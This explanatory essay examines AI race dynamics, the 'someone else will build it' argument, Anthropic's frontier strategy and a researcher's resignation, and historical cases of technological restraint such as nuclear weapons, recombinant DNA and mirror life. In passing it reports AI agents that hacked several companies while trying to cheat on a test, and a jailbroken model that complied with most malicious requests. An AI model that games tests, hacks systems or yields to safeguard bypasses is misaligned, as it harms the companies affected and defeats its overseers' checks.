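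Real developers can watch each other and change course. *Racing to Ruin* models two firms that advance until they choose to stop for good. Each further advance might trigger a disaster that ends both firms' profits. If each firm immediately sees when the other stops, rational firms never go beyond a certain point. A firm that stops there knows its rival will see it stop and no longer have a reason to continue.

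If news that one firm has stopped takes too long to reach the other, both may race until a disaster occurs. The same happens if each thinks the other is probably a fanatic who will never stop. Better monitoring usually helps, but when trust is moderate, it can also lead a firm to wait for its rival to stop first.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) presents a later model in which firms can slow down and speed up again. Safety knowledge grows at a steady rate, and disaster is possible only while the leading firm's capabilities are ahead of it. If the danger is low, the firms race. If it is moderate, both racing and keeping pace with safety knowledge are stable, and if it is high, racing is no longer stable. Self-interested firms could therefore restrain themselves without a government forcing them to, although the model assumes they know exactly how much capability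 is safe. Secret progress makes restraint harder, because a firm can build a larger lead before its rival responds.

These results don't necessarily contradict the claim that information makes races more dangerous, because they concern a different kind of information. Armstrong and colleagues consider information about how capable rivals are, which teams use to make a single choice, while Fudenberg and Koh consider information about what rivals are doing, which lets a firm respond to a rival's restraint by holding back too. An inspector who can confirm that a large training run has stopped, without revealing how good the model is, would help firms respond to each other's restraint while giving them less of the information about capabilities that makes races more dangerous.

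*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) estimates how much a race could shorten the period between AI that automates the engineering of AI systems and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. In the model, three racing companies get through this period in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Under a common rule chosen for their joint benefit, they would take 69 months, and the chance would fall to about 4%. If only one company adopted the slower pace, its rivals would slow down too, but not as much.

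Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from an illustrative scenario, so his results don't describe any actual company. He also finds that companies would slow to the common pace if they all published every discovery immediately, because none could then get ahead. In practice, companies keep some research private, and published findings would reach foreign rivals.

Experiments can test whether people behave as the models assume. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had paired players choose repeatedly between safe and unsafe development. An unsafe choice moved a player 1.5 steps instead of one and paid more, but it raised the risk of a setback if that player won or tied.

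Players were no more careful when this risk could reach 90% than when it could reach 60%, contrary to the researchers' prediction. Their general attitude to risk didn't predict their choices either. In a further analysis of 338 players, people chose the unsafe option more often after their opponent had done so. Falling behind also seemed to make them less careful, but that result was less robust. The risk fell only on the player who took it, so the experiment doesn't show how people respond to the risk of a shared catastrophe.

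### One mistaken laboratory is enough

Even without rivalry, a group can produce a result that most of its members oppose. In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) imagine scientists who accidentally create an airborne form of HIV. All of them are trying to do good. Most think publishing the discovery is too dangerous, but one disagrees and mentions it at a conference.

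If each of *N* people has a probability *p* of wrongly judging a harmful action to be good, and they judge independently, the chance that at least one goes ahead is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*

If 20 laboratories each have an independent 5% chance of wrongly judging an experiment safe and running it, the chance that at least one of them runs it is 1 − 0.95^20, or 64%. The experiment will probably happen even though each laboratory is unlikely to make the mistake. With 50 laboratories, the chance is 92%.

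This is a serious problem for research on dangerous pathogens, because a single team can act alone. A funding ban that stopped 12 of the 20 laboratories would lower the chance from 64% to 34%. But if the remaining eight were less careful and misjudged the danger 12% of the time, the chance would be back at 64%.

Few organisations can train a frontier AI model. With five companies and the same 5% error rate, the chance of at least one company making an error would be 23%. Rivalry is the larger problem in frontier AI, because the companies have strong commercial reasons to go ahead and don't judge independently. If hundreds of groups could afford the training, frontier AI would look more like pathogen research.

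The same calculation shows that joint pauses can easily fail. If a pause needs the consent of five companies and each has a 20% chance of wrongly refusing, the pause has a 67% chance of failing.

Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity", under which people who could act alone should hold back enough to cancel the bias. They could share their evidence, demand a larger expected benefit before acting, or follow the law or a majority vote. If the 20 laboratories voted, the chance of a majority wrongly approving the experiment would be less than one in a billion. That figure holds only if their errors are independent. If they all relied on the same flawed study, they could all be wrong, and a vote would not help.

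The obvious objection is that mavericks have done a lot of good. Bostrom and colleagues discuss Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked secret documents about the Vietnam War although most people with access to them presumably thought it wrong. The title of a forum post, *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, states this view more generally. Bostrom and colleagues answer that people may remember the successes better than the failures. They add that independent action may have helped in the past because people were too obedient for other reasons, which is less true of scientists today. The objection is also weaker for mistakes that can't be undone, such as releasing a virus that spreads, than for mistakes that can be corrected later, such as publishing a bad idea in a book.

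### Is AI a race at all?

All the models of rivalry assume that arriving first brings a large advantage. The blogger Scott Alexander disputes this in *Most Technologies Aren't Races*. Thomas Edison may have won the "race" for electricity, but every developed country now has it. Karl Benz and Henry Ford got rich from cars, yet Toyota became just as important. The computer's pioneers didn't secure lasting dominance for their countries either.

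Alexander thinks AI is usually more like stealth bombers than nuclear weapons, because a country two years behind has weaker AI rather than none. When the United States built stealth bombers, its enemies still had planes that were only slightly worse. He accepts that nuclear weapons were different, since a country either has them or doesn't.

If he is right, both the prize and the harm from falling behind are small. With a prize of 10 instead of 100, the prisoner's dilemma would end once the risk of catastrophe reached 1%, and rivals would have little reason to gamble. Catastrophe might also be less likely, which would weaken the case for a pause as well.

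Alexander makes an exception for AI that improves itself so quickly that a country six months behind finds its rival with fusion power and starships. But he thinks AI that changed this fast would almost certainly escape its makers' control, because they would have no time to correct it. He complains that people "want to have it both ways", calling AI an ordinary technology when someone raises its dangers but a decisive one when someone proposes a delay.

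A lead can be valuable even if AI doesn't improve itself overnight. In Gan's scenario, AI speeds up AI research so much that the second half of the progress takes only about three of the 18 months. A company three months behind would be only halfway there when the leader finished. Gan assumed this speed-up rather than measuring it.

The same scenario also supports Alexander's warning. Gan places three quarters of the danger in those last three months, when the leader gains the most from speed and has the least time to find mistakes. A country that expects this kind of race has a strong reason to fear losing it, but an even stronger reason to want an agreement that slows both sides before those months begin.

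## "If I do not build it, someone else will"

Until rivals agree to slow down, every engineer and company has to decide whether to take part. Those who do often say that somebody else would do the work if they refused. That may be true, but it does not by itself show that taking part is morally permissible. Philosophers have examined this argument since the 1970s, often with examples from weapons research.

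### George and the weapons laboratory

In *A Critique of Utilitarianism* (1973), the British philosopher Bernard Williams imagines George, a chemist with poor health and small children who can't find work. An older colleague offers to get him a decently paid job in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological weapons. George refuses because he opposes such weapons. The colleague replies that the laboratory will carry on without him, and that the job would go to another young chemist with no scruples, who would pursue the research with more zeal.

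Utilitarians, who judge acts by their results for everyone, would tell George to accept, because his family would have an income and the weapons would probably arrive later. Williams doubted that this was right. If only results matter, George is as responsible for what he fails to prevent as for what he does, so he can be obliged to make weapons because another man would make them more zealously. Williams thought this attacked George's integrity, because it requires him to drop his deepest commitments whenever other people's plans change which act has the best results.

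As a moral claim about one person's choice, argument C has four premises:

1. If I refuse, somebody else will do the work.
2. They will do it as soon, and the result will be at least as dangerous.
3. My refusal will have no other important effects, for example on what other people decide.
4. Taking part is wrong only if it makes the outcome worse.

So I may take part.

George's colleague makes a stronger version of the argument, which is that if George declines the job, the person hired instead would do more harm than he would. If that is true and only results matter, George has a duty to take the job.

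### The last ten per cent

Suppose an engineer's work would bring a dangerous AI model forward by 20 days. If she turned the job down, the company would hire somebody whose work would bring it forward by 18 days. She is 90% replaceable, and her decision changes the date by two days:

own effect = total effect × (1 − replaceability)

The result is the same on average if there is a 90% chance of an equally good replacement and a 10% chance of none.

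Ten per cent of a large effect can still be large. If her work added one in a million to the chance that AI kills all eight billion people, it would cause 8,000 deaths on average. After allowing for her replacement, she would still be responsible for 800 of them. Her share would fall to zero only if the replacement were certain, just as fast and just as good, which is rare in a field where companies compete fiercely for a few experts.

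The same discount applies to benefits. If the model also cures diseases, she can take credit for only a tenth of the cures.

Derek Parfit, another British philosopher, made a similar point about good deeds in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). In his example, four people are needed to work a lift that will save 100 trapped miners. I could be one of them, but a fifth person is ready to take my place, and I could save ten other people elsewhere on my own. I should save the ten, because the miners will survive either way. Dividing the credit equally among the four rescuers would wrongly favor joining them, since my share would be 25 lives. An engineer who is 90% replaceable at an AI company should likewise ask where she would be harder to replace.

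George's laboratory has one vacancy, so either he or his rival fills it. In research, though, "someone else will" often means that someone else will do it too. The world could have learned from Kawaoka's ferret experiments much of what it learned from Fouchier's, but each laboratory could also have an accident. If two such programmes each have a 2% chance of starting an outbreak, cancelling one cuts the combined chance from about 4% to 2%. Similarly, a second AI company's frontier model may add little that is new, but it is one more system that could escape or be stolen.

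### Harms that many people do together

In *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It* (1975), Jonathan Glover accepted that results matter most but argued that people overlook many of them. A scientist who refuses weapons work may encourage colleagues to refuse too, while accepting the work makes it easier for the next scientist to accept. These effects are relevant to premise 3 but hard to predict, and a quiet refusal by an unknown graduate may influence nobody.

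Glover also considered harms too small to notice. In his example, 100 armed bandits come to a village where 100 people are each about to eat a bowl of 100 beans. If each bandit takes one villager's bowl, he has plainly harmed somebody. If each instead takes one bean from every bowl, the villagers go just as hungry, though no bandit has made a noticeable difference to any of them. Glover concluded that each bandit is responsible for a fraction of the harm, even if nobody could detect that fraction.

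This rebuts the programmer's claim that one person among thousands can't matter, but it doesn't apply to someone who is fully replaceable. If another bandit would have taken the beans, staying at home saves none of them.

Parfit illustrated that problem with an example in which two people shoot a man at the same moment, and either bullet alone would have killed him. Each can truthfully say that the man would have died anyway. If that excused them, neither would have done anything wrong. He therefore held that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm people, even if it makes no difference by itself.

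Frontier AI companies are more like the two gunmen than like George, whose rival does nothing unless George refuses, because the companies are all building at the same time. Any one of them can say that the others would build it anyway, but they can't say this as a group. Parfit's principle gives the companies a good reason to stop together, but it gives less guidance to a company that wants to stop and can't persuade the rest.

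### Clean hands

Premise 4 would excuse too much. A hired killer can't defend himself in court by proving that his client had a second killer ready. Glover discussed the Russian writer Aleksandr Solzhenitsyn's line that a lie may come into the world and even dominate it, "but not through me". On this view, people are responsible above all for what they do themselves.

The usual objection is that keeping one's own conscience clear by refusing to take part may harm other people. Suppose a doctor is offered a job in a brutal prison, and the other candidate would ignore sick inmates. If she turns it down to keep her conscience clear, the inmates suffer. Most people would admire her for accepting, even though she would be joining an institution she thinks is wrong.

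The doctor takes the job because she expects her presence to make things better, and she can check each month whether it does. That is a much better defence than George's colleague offers when he says the laboratory won't go away. It also needs stronger evidence, because she could be wrong about how much good she does, and her salary gives her a reason to overestimate it.

AI developers don't intend to hurt anyone, so they are not like the hired killer either. They expose people to a risk in the hope of large benefits. But those people have not agreed to the risk, and another company's willingness to impose it doesn't change that.

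### Careful builders at the front

Anthropic was founded in 2021 by people who had left OpenAI, and its case for building frontier AI resembles the prison doctor's. *Core views on AI safety* (2023) explains that the company expected AI to matter as much as the industrial and scientific revolutions and was not confident that this would go well. *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how Anthropic's AI should behave, calls the company's position "a calculated bet". Anthropic thinks that "if powerful AI is coming regardless", it is "better to have safety-focused labs at the frontier than to cede that ground".

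A careful company could do good by building the most dangerous systems before a rival does and taking more precautions than the rival would. Its researchers can study the strongest models, which outsiders often can't. Governments and competitors may also listen to it more than to a critic who has never built such systems.

How much this achieves depends on who would otherwise be in the lead. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) cites evidence that Chinese developers are less careful. Only three of 13 leading Chinese developers had published any safety evaluations by 2025. When American government testers used a common trick to get round models' safeguards, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for American models.

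This is fairly good evidence about China. But if Anthropic closed, OpenAI and Google would be the most likely to take its place at the frontier, and the test doesn't show that they are less careful than Anthropic.

George can slow weapons development by working without enthusiasm. If Anthropic did the same, it would soon lose its customers and its place at the frontier, so it has to be good at building the technology it considers dangerous. Critics therefore charge that each careful entrant makes the others go faster.

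In a hypothetical case, the chance of catastrophe is 20% if no careful company enters the field. A careful company may build the technology first and more safely, but its entry also speeds up the field and leaves everyone less time for safety research. Entering reduces the overall risk only if the first effect outweighs the second.

| Careful company's chance of being first | Risk if it is first, before the effect of speed | Risk added by speed | Overall risk |
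|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 15% | 1 point | 19% |
| 40% | 15% | 3 points | 21% |
| 40% | 5% | 3 points | 17% |

Entry makes the world safer if the chance of being first times the reduction in risk is larger than the risk added by speed. In the first two rows, a 40% chance of a five-point reduction is an expected reduction of two points, so entry helps if speed adds one point of risk and does harm if it adds three. Nobody has measured any of these numbers for a real company.

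New entrants probably do speed up AI development. After OpenAI showed that a model could reason through problems step by step, DeepSeek built a similar one. The computer scientist Yejin Choi told Stanford's AI institute, HAI, that once a solution has a "proof of existence", others will find it in time. Competitors can also copy more directly through distillation, which means training their models on the outputs of another company's. Anthropic writes that Chinese companies stay close to the frontier partly by distilling American models. If so, each stronger model that Anthropic sells may also help the developers it worries about most.

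Anthropic also warns that a close race with China would pressure companies to release models sooner and with fewer precautions. The same reasoning applies to Anthropic's rivalry with OpenAI. In *Anthropic*, a page of notes on the company's 2023 statement, Matuschak complains that the statement doesn't discuss the company's effect on other laboratories or the incentives of its founders, funders and staff. He expects all three groups to face strong pressure to accelerate.

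The company's defenders can answer that OpenAI and Google were already competing when Anthropic arrived, so one more rival may have added little speed. To limit copying, Anthropic asks the American government to stop distillation by law and tighten controls on chip exports. It thinks these measures could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months over China. That lead would give American developers time for safety work, but only if competition with one another didn't prevent them from using it.

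A careful company also may not stay careful. Anthropic has dropped a pledge to halt development if it could not control the risks, as The Straits Times' *‘They’re playing with our lives’* (2026) notes. However, the company recently said it was acting to "prioritize safety over speed when the two are in tension", according to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026). Outsiders can check a promise to stop more easily than a promise to prioritise safety, so dropping the pledge weakened the evidence that the bet would succeed. But if rivals would have carried on, keeping the pledge could have taken the careful company out of the race when the danger was greatest.

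### A resignation

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigned from Anthropic and left the industry. He had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model. In posts on X, Coxon accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". He wrote that many people at OpenAI had not taken in what was at stake, and that people at Anthropic had but believed that "no one else will act responsibly" and that they therefore had to build superintelligence themselves.

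Coxon's colleagues did not dispute the danger. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (making AI act as people intend), put the chance that AI kills everyone within ten years at more than 10%. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Hubinger thought Anthropic was "trying its best" but had no plan yet for superintelligence. Fortune (2026) reports that Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team at Anthropic, said more senior employees were more worried. *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026) quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as agreeing with Coxon "much more than I disagree with him".

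Coxon and those who stay disagree about how to respond to the danger. Coxon thinks that rushing to solve alignment during a race requires "extraordinary confidence that there are no better trajectories available", and that a private company shouldn't take such a gamble. He considers agreements between American companies feasible, but thinks preventing a global race may require something as drastic as a temporary ban on improving models. Those who stay believe that if they stopped, the developers least worried about the danger would take the lead.

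Coxon's account partly supports Anthropic. If people at OpenAI understand the stakes less well, Anthropic's replacement would be less careful. Mills (2026) reports in *Scoop* that Coxon also told Axios he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat its competitors. He feared that it would in the future, saying, "If you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners". He had worked at Anthropic for only four months, so he can tell us more about how its staff reason than about its record. He left two months before his shares would have vested, which suggests sincerity, but he still owns shares in OpenAI.

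The case for staying applies to individuals as well as companies. If everyone who shares Coxon's fears resigns, the least worried people will build the models. But if they all stay, the company keeps the skilled staff it needs to go faster. Coxon said at Stanford in November that the companies "only give lip service to slowing down" to keep their employees from leaving in large numbers (Grayson, 2026, *Former Anthropic researcher urges AI development slowdown*). If he is right, worried employees have some power because they can threaten to resign, but they lose it if they never act on the threat.

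His resignation is also a test of premise 3. Anthropic could presumably find another pretraining researcher, so the direct effect on its models was small. But within a week his first post had 170 million views. *Two missing pieces in the AI safety discussion* (Smith, 2026) lists five researchers who had left AI companies with similar warnings since 2023, none of whom drew as much attention. Days later Amodei published a plan for slowing the whole industry. He gave other reasons for it, including that AI agents had hacked several companies while trying to cheat on a test, so it is unclear how much difference Coxon made. Coxon told the Stanford audience that he felt he was "still shouting into the wind". He thought organising nationally would achieve more than protests at companies.

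### How the belief makes itself true

Unlike a prediction of an eclipse, a prediction that nobody will slow AI down can affect the outcome, because the people who could slow it down may hear the prediction and act on it.

As in the two-country game, rivals who would all prefer to pause together may continue because each expects the others to continue. If there are five such companies, each can point to the other four as proof that its expectation was right, and its own decision to continue gives them the same excuse.

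The belief can also stop people from pursuing a law. Imagine a parliament of 100 members in which 60 would like to slow AI. Fifteen of those 60 think the cause is hopeless and work on other bills instead. The proposal fails with 45 votes, as the 15 predicted, but it would have passed if they had voted for it.

Something like this may have happened among advocates of AI safety. In a 2026 essay, Amodei writes that many of them, including Anthropic, had asked only for measures such as transparency laws and limits on chip exports. He admits that these were not enough, but says "they have felt like all that was possible". Stronger measures may have been impossible at the time, but if even the people most worried about AI don't ask for them, politicians have little reason to think anybody wants them.

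Changing people's expectations would not be enough if one of the five companies wanted to build superintelligence whatever the others did. The other four would then be right to believe that at least one rival wanted to go ahead regardless, and they would need a law or some other pressure to stop that company.

### Genies in the Senate

*Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (Leach, 2026) examines how such beliefs reach lawmakers, using six hearings on AI that a US Senate subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024. Leach reviewed 15 hours of testimony from 21 witnesses, sorted passages of about three lines each into themes, and looked for ideas that industry witnesses put forward and senators repeated. Three ideas stood out: AI will bring tremendous benefits, it is inevitable, and America must lead so that its values prevail.

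William Dally of the chip company NVIDIA told senators that "the AI genie is already out of the bottle". Senator Cory Booker also said "there's no way to put this genie in the bottle". Senator Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the subcommittee, said of a proposed pause, "I don't think it's going to happen". He compared AI to a gold rush with hardly anyone to enforce the law.

Leach concludes that the idea of inevitability directly affected how senators saw their own role. Blumenthal's remark illustrates this well, because senators can do something about a lack of rules. But the study shows what people said, not who persuaded whom. Booker spoke at the first hearing and Dally at the third, so Booker can't have taken the genie metaphor from Dally's testimony. Blumenthal also still supported regulation despite his doubts about a pause. In September 2023, he and a Republican colleague, Josh Hawley,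 proposed requiring developers of advanced AI to have a licence.

Leach describes the witnesses as overwhelmingly from the technology industry. Her own list puts eight of the 21 in that industry alone, and several more had worked in it or had other ties to it. She also notices a tension in what the companies told the senators, which was that AI is unstoppable but that strict rules could hold it back. The two claims are compatible if rules would only move development from America to China, which is why national rivalry becomes important here.

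### Imagined races

In *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025), Cambridge researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh argues that American companies and commentators describe a race with China to superintelligence, although there is little evidence that China is racing. If the US government acts on this story, China may decide that it has to race. Anthropic's *2028* takes the opposite view, that the Chinese government is highly motivated to lead in AI and has put tens of billions of dollars into AI and chips. That spending shows that China wants strong AI companies, but not that it would refuse a joint limit on the most dangerous systems. Even Anthropic objects to the word "race", because it suggests a finish line after which one side has won for good.

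Countries have misjudged a rival's speed before. In the late 1950s American politicians warned of a "missile gap", and according to some forecasts the Soviet Union would have hundreds of intercontinental missiles within a few years. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev encouraged the fear by boasting about his factories. In September 1961 American intelligence estimated that the Soviet Union had only 10 to 25 launchers, and the United States was ahead. The United States still built a much larger force. By 1970 both countries had more than 1,000 such missiles.

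The gap was imaginary, but the Soviet Union was a real rival that wanted long-range missiles and would have built some in any case. The episode shows that a false belief can make a real race larger and faster, and that better information may come too late to stop it. Coxon told Axios that work at Anthropic sometimes seemed to involve "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China, which helped justify pushing ahead.

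People may also overestimate how many of their fellow citizens want to race. In a 2025 survey of 2,000 American adults, 64% thought that superhuman AI should wait until it is proven safe or should never be built. Only 5% supported fast development with little regulation. The survey came from the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for such limits and chose the questions. It doesn't show how much people would give up for a slowdown, or what anyone in China wants. But it suggests that a politician who supported a slowdown could find voters.

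Companies benefit when lawmakers think AI is inevitable, since people put little effort into regulating what they think can't be stopped. That is a reason to check the claim, but it isn't evidence that the claim is false. Checking it means finding out whether rivals would continue if a company or a country stopped, how quickly they would catch up, and whether they would accept a limit that bound everyone.

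## Technologies that were delayed, limited or given up

Earlier technologies provide evidence on whether rivals would accept a limit. If development were inevitable, people would seldom have held back from a technology they stood to gain from. Katja Grace, of the research group AI Impacts, and Matthijs Maas, who studies AI governance, have each collected many cases in which people did hold back, but the cases differ greatly in what people gave up and for how long.

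### What counts as restraint

AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* counts a case if somebody could have expected to gain a lot from a technology but held back because of harms that would not fall directly on them. For example, a company would qualify if it dropped a profitable product because the product would poison a distant river, but not if it dropped the product because nobody would buy it.

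AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* gives rough estimates of the value forgone in three cases:

| Technology | Value forgone | What held it back |
|---|---|---|
| Geoengineering (deliberately cooling the planet) | $1–10 trillion a year by mid-century | Scientists and environmental groups opposed the necessary experiments |
| Nuclear power, in some countries | $1–10 billion and 1,000–10,000 lives a year | Local opposition grew into national movements |
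| Vaccine trials that deliberately infect volunteers | $1–10 trillion and 100,000 to a million lives in the Covid-19 pandemic | Ethics boards answer for harm to volunteers but not for delay |

The main reason to doubt these cases, according to Korzekwa (2023) in *What we've learned so far from our technological temptations project*, is that it's unclear who could have captured the value. An earlier Covid vaccine would have saved many lives, but Pfizer might not have sold many more doses. Argument C, the argument from inevitability, is about how tempted those who could build the technology are to do so, and the trillions in the table probably overstate that temptation.

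*Let's think about slowing down AI* (Grace, 2022) lists many other valuable technologies that concerns about safety or ethics have slowed, including fracking, genetically modified food and new recreational drugs. In one of Grace's examples, American regulators banned human trials of vaccines against strep A from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the bacterium killed 500,000 people a year. She concludes that people make real choices about technology, and that the economic forces opposing those choices are "feebler than commonly thought". The strep A ban also shows that restraint can be a mistake. If a vaccine would have worked, argument B, about the harm caused by delay, fully applies to the ban.

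In *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022), Maas defines restraint as a decision to refrain indefinitely from developing, or at least deploying, a technology. He also covers delays that nobody chose. Weavers, for example, went without the flying shuttle for about five thousand years, until 1733, apparently because nobody had thought of it. Maas has gathered about 160 candidate cases and says many need much more analysis. Only the deliberate cases are evidence against argument C.

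### Nuclear weapons

In March 1963 President John F. Kennedy said he was haunted by the feeling that, "unless we are successful", there might be ten nuclear powers by 1970 and 15 or 20 by 1975. There were four at the time, and there are nine today. Kennedy wasn't simply wrong, because he was describing what might happen if governments failed to prevent the spread of nuclear weapons, and they then did a good deal to prevent it.

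Countries wanted nuclear weapons for security and prestige. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, the five that had already tested one could keep their weapons for the time being, while the other members promised not to acquire any. In return, those members got access to civilian nuclear technology and a promise of disarmament talks. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency check that nobody diverts uranium or plutonium from civilian plants, which are large and hard to hide. Many countries could also rely on an American promise to defend them instead of building their own weapons. When South Korea and Taiwan began to work on weapons anyway, American pressure helped stop them. South Africa built six bombs and then dismantled them.

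Maas counts between 31 and 38 nuclear weapons programmes that states undertook or considered. Nine states have nuclear weapons today, so roughly three quarters of those programmes were abandoned. The count includes ideas that never got far, so this share overstates how often states gave up serious programmes. Still, Barnett and colleagues treat nuclear weapons as a technology without a substitute, and most of the countries that considered building them found that they could do without them.

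The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty has lasted for more than half a century, with some failures. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined. Iraq joined but ran a secret weapons programme, whose extent inspectors discovered only after the Gulf War of 1991. North Korea joined, announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a nuclear bomb in 2006. The treaty also has not made the five nuclear-armed states it recognises disarm, so it has limited the technology rather than ended it.

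### Biological weapons

President Richard Nixon ended the American biological weapons programme in 1969. The weapons were unreliable in battle, the United States already had nuclear ones, and a cheap means of mass killing would mostly help poorer enemies. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 banned the development, production and stockpiling of such weapons but provided for no inspectors. A country that suspected another of cheating could complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

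The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention and then violated it for most of two decades by expanding its own programme, partly behind a supposedly civilian organisation, Biopreparat. The programme employed tens of thousands of people and worked on agents that included anthrax, plague and smallpox. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people, and the government blamed bad meat. A senior scientist who defected in 1989 told British intelligence how large the programme was, and President Boris Yeltsin admitted its existence in 1992. Korzekwa calls this the best example he can think of in which a government did in secret what it could not do openly.

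Anyone who predicted in 1972 that the Soviet Union would continue its biological weapons program was right, but that didn't mean the United States should have one too. The United States didn't need its own anthrax to be secure, because its other weapons deterred an attack. A rival's cheating is a reason to abandon a ban only if the side that keeps to it loses something important.

Checking compliance has remained the weak point of the ban on biological weapons. A factory that grows bacteria for vaccines looks much like one that grows them for weapons, and talks on an inspection system collapsed in 2001 when the United States rejected the draft. The ban has nevertheless survived, and no government now openly claims a right to these weapons.

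### Recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms. Some feared that a common gut bacterium carrying genes from a tumour virus might escape and spread cancer. In July 1974 a group led by the biochemist Paul Berg, who had postponed such an experiment himself, asked scientists worldwide to put off certain experiments. In February 1975 about 140 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California. They agreed that most of the work could resume with precautions matched to its risks, and that a few experiments should wait.

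The pause lasted about seven months. The National Institutes of Health turned the recommendations into rules for the researchers it funded, and committees at each university checked that laboratories followed them. Officials relaxed the rules over the following years, as the harms people feared did not appear. By 1982 patients could buy human insulin made by bacteria.

The Asilomar pause held until the scientists chose to end it. Few laboratories could do the experiments, the same few agencies funded most of them, and a researcher who waited lost some months rather than a career. The 2014 pause on funding gain-of-function research also led to new rules, though the government imposed that one. Asilomar is good evidence that competing scientists can stop for long enough to agree on precautions, but it provides little evidence about whether they would give up a valuable field permanently.

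### Human cloning and heritable editing

Scottish scientists announced in 1997 that they had cloned a sheep, Dolly, and many countries soon banned the cloning of people. In 2005 the UN General Assembly called on its members to do the same in a non-binding declaration. Almost 30 years after Dolly, no one has credibly reported a cloned baby, although Chinese scientists announced cloned monkeys in 2018. Grace finds this striking because countries held back without any explicit agreement, even though she thinks cloning and genetically modifying people would make countries more competitive.

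It's hard to say how much moral restraint has held back human cloning. Dolly was the only lamb born from 277 cloning attempts, so a doctor who tried the method on people would expect many failed pregnancies. Most couples who can't conceive also have alternatives, such as donated eggs or sperm. Few people wanted cloning enough to take such risks.

Heritable editing, which changes an embryo's genes in a way that later generations inherit, appeals to more people because it might prevent genetic diseases. In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had edited to try to make them resistant to HIV. Other scientists condemned the work, and a Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison. The existing rules and norms did not stop him, but his punishment probably discouraged others.

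In *Scientists Concerned Latest Gene Editing of Human Embryos Could "Open the Floodgates"*, Tangermann (June 2026) reported that a team under Dieter Egli at Columbia University had edited two sites in the DNA of single-cell human embryos. The team used base editing, a gentler method than earlier attempts had used, and wanted to show that it avoids the damage those attempts caused. The team did not start any pregnancies. Alexis Komor, a pioneer of genome editing, said that Egli's team might have broken a "gentleman's agreement" and that the "cat's out of the bag".

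The limit on making edited babies was still in place, as far as anyone knew, but the limit on practising on embryos was only an understanding among scientists, and American law did little to support it. Congress has long refused to fund research that destroys embryos, but private funders can pay for it instead. Egli's work had support from Nucleus Genomics, a company that screens embryos for fertility patients. If base editing proves safe, the most widely accepted objection to making edited babies will no longer apply, leaving only the more disputed moral ones.

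### Why mirror bacteria could be dangerous

Biologists are trying to give up mirror life before anyone knows how to make it. The case for doing so depends on how a mirror bacterium would fare outside the laboratory, which Cooper and Sweere (2026) examine in detail in *Microbial Primer*.

A mirror bacterium's main difficulty would be finding food, because most sugars and amino acids in nature would have the wrong handedness for it. But some nutrients, including glycerol and several common products of metabolism, have no handedness, and soil, fresh water and animal bodies contain enough of them for slow growth. Evolution could also widen its diet. Some ordinary bacteria can already live on the mirror form of glucose, even though that form is rare in nature.

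Few things could kill mirror bacteria. Viruses destroy more bacteria than anything else, but they could not reproduce in a mirror cell because the cell couldn't read their genes. Single-celled predators might swallow mirror bacteria but would struggle to digest them. Suppose every 100 ordinary bacteria in a pond produce 100 new ones a day and lose 100 to viruses and predators, so their number stays the same. If every 100 mirror bacteria produced only 20 a day but lost only ten, their number would grow by 10% a day and double in about a week.

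The human body might be similarly defenceless. Immune cells detect bacteria with receptors that fit particular molecules, much as a left glove fits a left hand, and most of these receptors would miss the mirror versions. The body's slower defences, including most antibodies, depend on that detection. They also need enzymes to cut up bacterial proteins and display the pieces, and mirror proteins resist cutting. Cooper and Sweere compare the result with rare inherited disorders that disable one part of the immune system. At least 40% of patients with these disorders die despite aggressive treatment, and mirror bacteria would probably escape several parts at once. They would not need toxins to be dangerous, because bacteria constantly enter through small breaches in the skin and gut, and a healthy body survives by clearing them.

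Some antibiotics should still work against mirror bacteria, since their molecules either have no handedness or come in both forms. But antibiotics normally rely on the immune system to clear the remaining bacteria. Plants and animals would face the same problem, and nobody could treat whole forests or oceans. Researchers might make the bacteria dependent on an artificial nutrient to guard against accidents, but someone else could later remove that safeguard.

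Much about the danger of mirror cells is uncertain. The parts of the immune system that don't depend on handedness might compensate for the parts that fail. Natural substances might also poison mirror cells in ways nobody has tested. The best evidence comes from experiments with mirror molecules. In one, researchers could still detect a strand of mirror DNA in pond water after a year, whereas ordinary DNA lasted a day. This shows how well mirror molecules resist decay, but a living cell also has to survive cold, drought and lack of nutrients, and handedness doesn't help with those.

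### The warning of December 2024

In *Confronting risks of mirror life* (Adamala, Agashe and colleagues, 2024), published in *Science*, 38 scientists wrote that they could not rule out mirror organisms causing lethal infections in a substantial fraction of plant and animal species, including humans. They recommended that nobody create mirror organisms unless compelling evidence showed the danger to be much smaller than it seemed. Most had begun as sceptics. Two of the 38, writing in Think Global Health, say that the group included two Nobel laureates and that some members had spent years working towards the technology.

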